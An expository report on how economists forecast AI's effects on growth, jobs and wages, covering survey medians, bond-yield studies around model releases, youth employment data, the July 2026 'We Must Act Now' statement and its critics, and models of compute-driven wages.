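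The economists' median forecasts of growth to 2030 were 2.0 percent for the slow scenario, 2.6 for the moderate and 3.3 for the rapid. Weighting these by the average probability they gave each scenario yields 2.5 percent, which matches their overall forecast. If they doubled the probability of rapid progress to 28 percent, the result would rise only to 2.6 percent. By their own reasoning, then, a large error about AI's abilities could produce only a small error about growth. The institute's other panel of experts gave the rapid scenario higher odds in February 2026 but produced much the same economic forecasts.

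The questionnaire may have encouraged cautious forecasts, because it displayed past growth rates prominently beside each question. Davidson had made a similar complaint about the 2018 survey of economists. But in their written explanations, most economists cited slow adoption and physical bottlenecks, as sceptics usually do, along with an ageing population and trade wars. Those who forecast the fastest growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs.

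The expected changes in work and incomes are larger. The labour force participation rate in the table below is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Latest figure in the survey | Economists, 2050 | Economists, 2050, if rapid | AI experts, 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
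| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect faster growth than economists do but a lower income for the typical household, because they expect less of the growth to go to workers. The fall in labour force participation is partly due to ageing. Economists still expect participation to drop to 59.2 percent in the slow scenario, so rapid AI progress accounts for the remaining 4.2 points of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. Economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2050 is only 6 percent even if progress is rapid, so they expect most people without work to have stopped looking for it.

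These medians are very uncertain. If progress is rapid, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1 to 7 percent. The institute also combined all the economists' forecasts for this scenario into one distribution, which gives about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050. That would be a much bigger change than the median forecast, though still far from an economy without human workers.

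Economists and the public disagree more about policy than about the forecasts. About 72 percent of economists support retraining for displaced workers, as do most of the public. Only 14 percent of economists support a government job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public, and 37 percent support a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 48 percent of the public. The median economist expected the basic income to reduce labour force participation by two percentage points without affecting growth.

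### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham compiled growth forecasts in 2025 and concluded from them that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists forecast modest growth mainly because they expect AI to be less capable than its developers do. The Forecasting Research Institute came to the opposite conclusion when it broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

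| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario is likely | 0.3% |

Setting uncertainty aside, about 98 percent of the disagreement is about economic effects. That figure is slightly too high because the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and so counts disagreement over how likely each one is as economic. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Since moderate progress adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth, a gap of that size changes the overall forecast by about a quarter of a point.

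The result is less convincing for 2050, because the scenarios end in 2030. An economist who expects slow progress until 2030 but superintelligence by 2040 might forecast very fast growth for 2050, and the calculation would attribute that forecast to an unusual opinion about economics.

Cunningham was also comparing economists with the leaders of AI companies, rather than with one another. Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth is higher than even the survey's AI experts considered likely. If progress is rapid, the median AI expert gives only a 10 percent chance of growth above 9.3 percent in the late 2040s. The leaders of AI companies may be imagining systems far beyond the survey's rapid scenario. If so, Cunningham could be right about why they disagree with economists, even if the institute is right about why economists disagree with one another.

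### Other polls

In another survey, leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Charles Jones and Robert Gordon, expected the world economy to grow by around 2 percent a year over the coming century, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. Most gave a 90 percent range of 1 to 4 percent. Tamay Besiroglu, who now runs the company Mechanize, described the survey in a conversation with Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford in October 2025. He contrasted the economists with AI experts who predict growth of over 100 percent a year once AI can replace all kinds of human labour.

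A range that stops at 4 percent implies that transformative AI is unlikely at any time in the next hundred years. But Alma Mater's account does not name or date the survey, so the respondents may have answered before recent progress in AI. The 2018 survey that Davidson used had a similar average forecast of 2.1 percent growth in output per person. The institute's 2.5 percent is for total American output, so the small difference is not good evidence that economists have raised their forecasts.

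The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls prominent American economists and has asked them whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel represents the top of the profession better than the institute's 69 volunteers, but its members rate their agreement with a statement instead of giving a number. An economist who expects growth of 3 percent and one who expects 10 percent could both agree that AI will raise growth substantially.

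In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) collected the views of 16 leading economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. According to the Windfall Trust, they split almost evenly three ways on whether AI was already reducing employment. Jason Furman called the overall effect "small to zero". Autor expected effects within five to ten years and warned that institutions were unprepared, while Michael Strain noted that real wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution. A newspaper chose these 16 people, so the proportions are weak evidence of what economists in general believe, but they do show that eminent economists disagreed even about AI's current effects.

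Economists who follow the job market expect little change soon. The panel that Indeed Hiring Lab surveyed in mid-2026 forecast on average that American unemployment would rise from 4.29 percent in July 2026 to 4.38 percent in June 2027. Of the panel, 52 percent expected AI to be at least a mild drag on jobs over that year, 35 percent expected a net gain and 13 percent expected no effect. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that experts don't know how or where AI will affect jobs.

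### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices are evidence about investors, not economists, but investors lose money if they are wrong. The relevant price is the long-term real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has less reason to save now. So does someone who expects AI to kill everyone. If enough people think either, lenders become scarce and the real rate rises. In its simplest form the theory is

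r = δ + p + γg,

where r is the real rate, δ is ordinary impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event after which savings are useless, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 2, a common choice, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 5 percent would raise the real rate by six percentage points. A 6 percent yearly risk of extinction would do the same. The formula leaves out uncertainty, which pushes rates down because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

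Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish turned this into a test of when investors expect transformative AI. In *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know), they observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), an academic paper, develops the argument. A version from June 2026 also compares countries and finds higher real rates where people expect faster growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but most of them used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation.

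In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

### What happens to yields when a new model appears

Many things besides AI affect interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines how bond yields changed around dates when investors learned something about AI. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because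 some outsiders had early access.

To see whether this could be luck, they compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random ones. After allowing for the number of different bonds they tested, chance would produce a change this large about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time in a window of 30 days. A second test, which makes no assumptions about how companies time their releases, gives 8 and 15 percent. The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

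Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts on Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 good-news releases. They did not rise around the others, although a simple theory predicts that they would. One possible reason is that those releases were not really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose around them by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases.

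Taken literally, the simple theory implies that a typical release lowered either investors' forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Neither is believable when added up over 30 releases. The first would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the usual 2 percent. The second would mean that investors in late 2022 saw at least a 2.9 percent chance every year of extinction or of abundance so great that savings no longer mattered.

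Interpretations of the result have therefore changed. Farboodi presented an earlier version of the paper at a workshop. MIT FutureTech's account of the workshop, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, reported that markets were not predicting imminent transformative AI and that new models seemed to lower growth expectations. The 2026 version concludes only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously and leaves open whether they expect faster or slower growth.

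Even that conclusion depends on AI news being the cause. Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently around releases than at other times, and it would be odd for AI news to move government bonds but not shares in the leading maker of AI chips. Two of the releases also came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping any single date changes the result little, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

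### Can yields fall because investors are optimistic?

Several economists have argued that good news about AI could lower yields even if investors expect faster growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who depend on wages face a poorer future, so they save more and put the money in safe bonds. Ricardo Caballero gets a similar result because the rich gain most from an AI boom and save the largest share of their gains.

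Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes the government more likely to repay its debts in full, because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. The yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.066 percentage points in the three days around each of 17 releases. By their calculation, about 0.01 percentage points of extra annual growth would be enough to produce that fall. But if investors had come to see government debt as safer, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did.

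The effect may also depend on whether the new model is open, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones. That would fit Maresca's explanation if investors think open models spread the gains more widely, though the comparison splits an already small sample into smaller groups.

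Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gave people more of what they already have, an extra dollar would soon be worth little to them. If it created new things to buy, such as treatments that slow ageing, people might save as much as ever to afford them. Real rates could then stay low during very fast growth.

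Investment by technology companies suggests much more optimism than bond yields do. The five largest builders of data centres spent about $380 billion in 2025, and Jessica and Jonathan Wachter estimate that this will reach $755 billion in 2026. According to the Windfall Trust, they calculated that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by about 170 percent for such spending to pay off. American GDP in 2030 would then be between 5 and 58 percent higher, depending on whether further booms follow.

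In their model, average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, compared with ten under the simple formula. The rate rises so little because people save heavily in case the next boom doesn't come. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that investors expect ordinary growth. Companies' spending is not conclusive either, since they may be building too much, or building mainly to keep a rival from getting ahead.

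## What changed economists' minds, and what did they sign in 2026?

Economists who have explained why they now take AI more seriously mostly cite something they saw AI do. They seldom mention growth models, and most had not yet seen much effect on the economy as a whole.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

Alex Imas was fairly sceptical when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. In late 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model, which works through a question step by step before answering, and Imas began to think AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution or more. In *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, an April 2026 New York Times report, Ben Casselman adds that other economists had changed their minds only in the previous few months, after seeing Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes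 software on request, and the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

Luis Garicano also pointed to Claude Code. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that nobody could still doubt AI's importance after what had happened in the previous six to eight weeks. Garicano thought it very likely that AI would bring a revolution as big as the Industrial Revolution, but in cognitive rather than physical work.

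Coding agents were well suited to persuading economists, who write a lot of code. In *Three Ways Terminal AI Has Changed How I Work*, Mike Konczal (2026) reports that these tools made economic research faster and let one person take on more. He couldn't tell whether this would lead to fewer researchers or to more research from each of them, and he worried that beginners would never learn the basics.

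Economists who use coding agents every day get good evidence of what AI can do with a data set, but little evidence of what it can do in hospitals or on building sites. They could come to assume that the whole economy is changing as fast as their own work, and some of them suspect AI developers of making the same mistake.

Most of the economists Casselman interviewed had changed their minds about what might happen soon, not about what had already happened. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania thought AI had not yet affected the labour market or radically changed companies' productivity, but said "I think it's coming". Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, objected that people pay too much attention to what the technology can do. Hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them, and companies adopted video calls only when a pandemic forced them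 to. But nearly one in five American companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, and Brynjolfsson did not expect the gains to take decades this time.

Imas thought the speed of adoption would determine how much AI harmed workers, because slow adoption would give people time to move into new roles. An economist can be very worried about a fast transition without expecting unusual growth, which may be why the profession's tone changed much more than its forecasts.

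### Canaries in the coal mine

The labour data that drew the most attention came from Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their August 2025 paper, reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Miners used canaries to detect gas because the birds fell ill before people did, and the title suggests that young workers may likewise be the first to suffer.

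The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The researchers follow a fixed set of these firms month by month from January 2021, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compare people of the same age across the groups. Older workers provide a check, because if an industry slump were the cause, experienced people should have lost their jobs too.

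The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) extends the data to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

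The 13 and 19 percent figures measure different things, so the gap has not grown from one to the other. The 13 percent figure allowed for changes that affected whole firms, whereas the 19 percent figure is a plain comparison. By the plain comparison, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The researchers prefer the plain comparison because it requires no modelling choices. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* also discloses that the estimates that allow for changes at firms became more sensitive to modelling choices after the researchers improved their data.

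They found no sign of mass job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss more of those they already had. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

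The study's main weakness is that the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education. The table shows, in percentage points, how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
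| Exposure to higher interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

None of the four estimates in the last two rows is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. One explanation is that something other than AI has made life harder for recent graduates. Another is that AI is replacing graduates in particular, because it is good at the book knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

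The more and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although the more exposed ones had returned to about their earlier relative position by November 2022. The sample overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore do not claim that AI caused the gap. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation.

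Even the idea of exposure is disputed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of it and found that they disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several measures and found the gap with each.

Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. A review published by Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, concludes that the evidence as a whole is inconclusive and that it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. The original study gave economists a specific, measurable reason to worry about AI and jobs, but a hiring gap in one age group has almost no bearing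 on whether growth could reach 10 or 30 percent.

### Acemoglu's change of mind

Daron Acemoglu has become more worried about disruption without adopting the explosive-growth view. In July 2026 he told Benjamin Guggenheim (2026), in the Washington Post newsletter *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the acceleration in AI's abilities around the turn of the year had surprised him. He thought agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks, and that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years, which would be hugely disruptive. He still thought it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level work within a couple of years, a prediction he attributed to Dario Amodei.

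In 2024 Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks over ten years. His new figure is about twice that, if he means tasks that firms will actually hand over to AI. Multiplying it by the 14.4 percent cost saving in his old formula gives a total factor productivity gain of about 1.4 percent over the decade, or less than 0.15 percent a year. A technology can put many people out of work while doing their jobs only slightly more cheaply, so his greater alarm about jobs is consistent with a low estimate for growth.

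He was not much more impressed with AI after the summer's public debate. In August he told Fortune (2026) that using AI still takes "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

### Four sentences

The statement "We Must Act Now" appeared on 13 July 2026. According to its press release (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Reuters counted 15 laureates that morning (*Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact*, 2026). More than half of the first signatories were economists (SiliconANGLE, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, 2026). Later that week, the total was approaching 2,000 (Axios, *Top economists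 issue warning on AI's implications*).

The whole statement is four sentences long.

| | What the signers assert | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | AI may become radically more powerful in the next ten years | How likely this is |
| Second | This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster | How likely this is, when it would happen and how fast the economy would grow |
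| Third | It could displace workers on a large scale and could greatly raise living standards | Which effect would be larger, and who would gain |
| Fourth | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand transformative AI and to steer AI so that it complements people | What they should do, and who should decide |

The first three sentences describe only what "may" or "could" happen, so someone can sign them honestly whether they give such a transformation a 5 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. The ten years apply to AI's power, and the transformation has no date. The signers don't claim that AI is already reducing employment. An economist could therefore have forecast growth of 2.5 percent for the late 2040s, like the median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and signed without contradiction.

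Only the fourth sentence contains a "must", and it calls for both understanding AI better and steering it. Hardly any economist would object to understanding AI better, but steering is much more contentious, and most of the dispute has been about that word.

### One text, many reasons

Acemoglu signed because of the fourth sentence. He wrote that he could not have signed the original version and had helped to revise it. On X he argued that AI should complement people and that this "requires a redirection", because the industry's pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace them from meaningful work. In June he gave Fortune (2026) an example of the AI he wants, a tool that reliably picks out the best research in a field and lets a worker question it. Such a tool would help people do things they could not do before, instead of speeding up their existing tasks.

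Korinek's reason was the need to prepare. He said in the press release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI might give them only a few years. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog and wanted a coordinated effort to make it clearer. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, saw the uncertainty itself as a reason to act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted people to make decisions about AI democratically rather than leave the outcome to markets, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

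These aims can conflict. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and researchers at OpenAI and Google signed the same statement as Acemoglu, although their employers are among the companies pursuing the goal that Acemoglu wants them to abandon. Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who usually disagree about what governments should do, both signed. *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’* (Wong, 2026) also names the investor Vinod Khosla as a signatory. Khosla had predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80 percent of jobs by 2030, a very different forecast from Acemoglu's 10 percent within ten years.

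Axios attributes the statement's broad support to its "tight and vague" text. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it gave governments no principle to follow. He would have included the principle that companies should design AI to help workers, not replace them.

The signers also had no common forecast for jobs. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which quotes the technology newsletter Platformer.

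The political scientist Dave Karpf considers the statement so bland that no academic economist could disagree with it, and describes it as a request for research funding. He thinks the organisers wanted an alarming title above a list of famous names, which helps the AI industry keep investors excited. Karpf is right that the statement commits its signers to very little. But if it is that bland, it is harder to explain why economists didn't sign anything like it ten years earlier, when AI might also have kept improving.

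The subject had become more respectable. Korinek once felt he had to warn his future colleagues at the University of Virginia that he was going to work on advanced AI. In July 2026 the university's business school published a news story about his role in organising the statement, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), which noted that five other members of the university's faculty had signed. An economist can now put their name to a statement about transformative AI without risking much, however likely they think it is.

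### The economists who refused

Andrew McAfee, who has worked on the subject with Brynjolfsson for 15 years and founded a company with him, did not sign the letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he found its "may" and "could" too timid. He considered an economic transformation somewhere between likely and certain, though he did not expect an unprecedented one by 2030.

McAfee objected that the third sentence mentions lost jobs before higher living standards. His main objection was to building new institutions before anyone knows what AI will do, which he calls "upstream governance". So he edited the statement, making a stronger prediction and asking less of governments. In his version, AI is "likely" to become radically more powerful and will bring major gains as well as harms, and leaders must build the ability to respond quickly to problems.

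The economist David Henderson accepted the statement's first two numbered points, but he thought the word "steer" in the call to act that followed sounded a lot like government control. He was disappointed that Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's more free-market colleague, had signed.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made the fullest case against steering. He objected on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and developed the argument on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Economists normally ask anyone who proposes a regulation to identify a market failure, show that the regulation would fix it and consider how it might fail. Cochrane said the signers had done none of this. He also saw no shortage of AI research that the statement needed to correct.

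Cochrane preferred to deal with problems as they appeared, as governments did with air safety. He argued that vague fears had held back nuclear power for a generation. If companies needed permission to release a model, officials would be tempted to censor its answers, and large companies might welcome rules that kept out new competitors. He hoped AI would be one of the defining technologies of the age. He accepted that some people's wages would fall, as skilled weavers' wages did when automated looms arrived, but he expected displaced workers to find other jobs, as farmers did after the tractor. The comparison with farmers is weaker if machines can do the new jobs too.

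The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn’t Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, made the more practical objection that the statement names no actions. If the organisers later published specific proposals, readers would associate him with them whether he agreed or not. Smith suspected that Acemoglu had contributed the words about steering, and he doubted that such steering was possible. James Watt could not have known in 1765 what people would use steam engines for, let alone whether they would create more jobs than they destroyed. Smith said he would consider signing if the organisers added details.

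Acemoglu told critics that steering must be "a first priority", since the industry is already heading in a direction it chose. Korinek and Agrawal had argued in the press release that anyone who waits for certainty, or for the full transformation, will act too late. None of the three named a policy, so Smith's objection stands. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's post, called it "a very fair point".

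Whether Cochrane is right to wait depends mostly on how fast AI spreads. If it takes twenty years, governments can watch what happens and correct their mistakes, but if it takes three, a new programme for displaced workers might start after most of them had lost their jobs. Governments can prepare for that without steering the technology. Casselman points out that American unemployment insurance excludes many new graduates, who may be among the first to need it, and that retraining is often slow and badly funded. McAfee's edited statement would support fixing both. Korinek doubted this would be enough, because the safety net exists to help people through temporary shocks and AI "might actually be a more permanent shock".

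## Do economists now study an economy that does not need human labour?

If AI is the permanent shock that Korinek described, the economy that follows may not need people to work. The people who published Korinek's lecture on transformative AI summed up its uncomfortable conclusion as "the economy doesn't need us". Economists now study that economy in some detail. They model its wages and taxes and disagree about who would own it. They have written much less about whether governments and companies would keep serving people whose work they no longer needed.

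Human economic irrelevance is a state in which output would hardly change if people stopped working. Even then, people could all have jobs and earn more than they do now.

### When the price of compute sets wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives an economy that does not need human labour from two assumptions. The first is that every kind of work, physical or mental, can eventually be done with some finite amount of compute, which makes replacing people possible but not necessarily cheap. The second is that the supply of compute, though limited at any moment, grows without end.

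Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods or defending a country, has to expand for output to grow indefinitely. The rest is supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and, Restrepo suspects, academic economics.

Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. The number of people is limited, so if only people did some essential job, that job would limit the economy's growth while everything else became plentiful. It would then be worth paying almost any price for compute to do that job. Supplementary work can stay entirely human, but only where people do it for less than the compute would cost.

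From then on, a worker is worth the compute that their work saves. If a person's most demanding task would take c units of compute, and one more unit of compute adds A to output, then

wage = A × c.

An example with invented numbers shows what follows. There are 100 workers, and output depends on two kinds of bottleneck work, X₁ and X₂:

Y = 2√(X₁X₂).

One unit of compute does one unit of the first kind of work. A unit of the second kind takes either one worker or four units of compute. At the start there are 100 units of compute, which do all the work of the first kind, and people do all the work of the second.

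| Units of compute | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 2 | 200 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| 399,600 | 200,000 | 2 | 200 | 0.1% |

Until there are 400 units of compute, people are cheaper than machines at the second kind of work, and wages rise because compute is becoming plentiful while workers remain scarce. At 400 units, the compute that could replace a worker costs as much as the worker, so wages cannot rise further. They stay at twice their original level while labour's share of income falls from half to a thousandth.

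If everyone stopped working, output would fall by 1 percent in the fourth row and by 0.1 percent in the last. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". The actual loss could be far smaller than in the table. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 computations a second and the economy's eventual computing capacity at up to 10^54. Ten billion brains would provide less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that maximum.

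Wages rose smoothly in the example because machines could do the second kind of work before it was worth using them. Suppose instead that nobody found out how to automate it until there were 3,600 units of compute. By then the wage would have reached 6. The discovery would immediately cut it to 2, even though output would jump from 1,200 to 2,000. Restrepo thinks the real transition could mix the two patterns, with some workers earning large temporary premiums while others suddenly lose theirs.

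Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than they would be with no automation. Workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so employers elsewhere must pay them at least as much. But the proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land or energy, its workers would have to compete with the machines for those resources.

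### Objections to Restrepo

In *Discussion*, their official comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would necessarily gain. Today's workers already benefit from a good deal of automation, so an economy without any is a low standard to beat. In the example, people would earn 1 without machines, so a fall in wages from 6 to 2 satisfies Restrepo's guarantee but would not feel like a gain to anyone who lived through it. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

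They also question the production function, which implies that doubling every kind of work always doubles output. Rare minerals could prevent that. The function also has to represent people's satisfaction, and what people want changes as they get richer: they spend more on health care, education and entertainment, and some may want interesting work for its own sake.

Their last objections are about the supply of compute, which Restrepo assumes will grow. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. A study of computer vision found that it would still pay to employ people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stopped growing before it became cheap enough, people could keep doing much of the work indefinitely.

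In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues pointed out that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16 percent, compared with a human average of 62 percent. Later models have scored far above 16 percent, which weakens the case that hard reasoning will need impossibly large amounts of compute but has little bearing on the cost of physical work.

Thompson and colleagues also make Restrepo's conclusion easier to reach in one respect. For output to grow without limit, machines only need to do a set of tasks large enough to keep the economy growing. They don't need to replace athletes, for example, which is hard to imagine because sport is interesting partly as a human struggle.

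### Does human work have an upper limit?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier result for wages. They break work into very small steps and rank them by how much compute a machine needs for each. Adding up a column of numbers is near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground is much higher, though people find it easy. As computing improves, automation moves up the ranking.

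Economists have traditionally expected new tasks to replace the ones that machines take over. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs contain no new tasks when they are broken down into these small steps. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before chatbots existed. A machine that can do every step can therefore do new jobs as soon as somebody invents them.

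In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. The table uses their basic equations, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, to show the wage at three and nine units of capital per worker.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1 | 4 |
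| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At first automation raises wages, because machines take over some tasks and people become the scarce input for the rest. With three units of capital per worker, the wage then falls back to 1 once machines can do three quarters of the tasks. There isn't enough capital to do everything machines could do, so some people have to do those tasks for no more than it costs to use a machine, and competition lowers everyone else's wage to the same level, even though a quarter of all tasks still require people. As the share of tasks machines can do goes from 50 to 75 percent, output rises by a third but the wage falls by more than half. If investment has raised capital to nine units per worker by then, the wage at 75 percent is 4 instead of 1.

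The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The brain's finite computing capacity suggests that there is. If so, machines eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever as long as enough very hard tasks remain. Otherwise, they still collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation. On the first, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, and output and wages both grow about as fast as they did over the past century. On the second and third, all tasks are automated within 20 years and five years respectively. Growth can be ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. On the fourth, machines quickly take over many tasks, perhaps most office work, but a long series of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover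 once investment has caught up. Early on, the fourth path would be hard to distinguish from the second.

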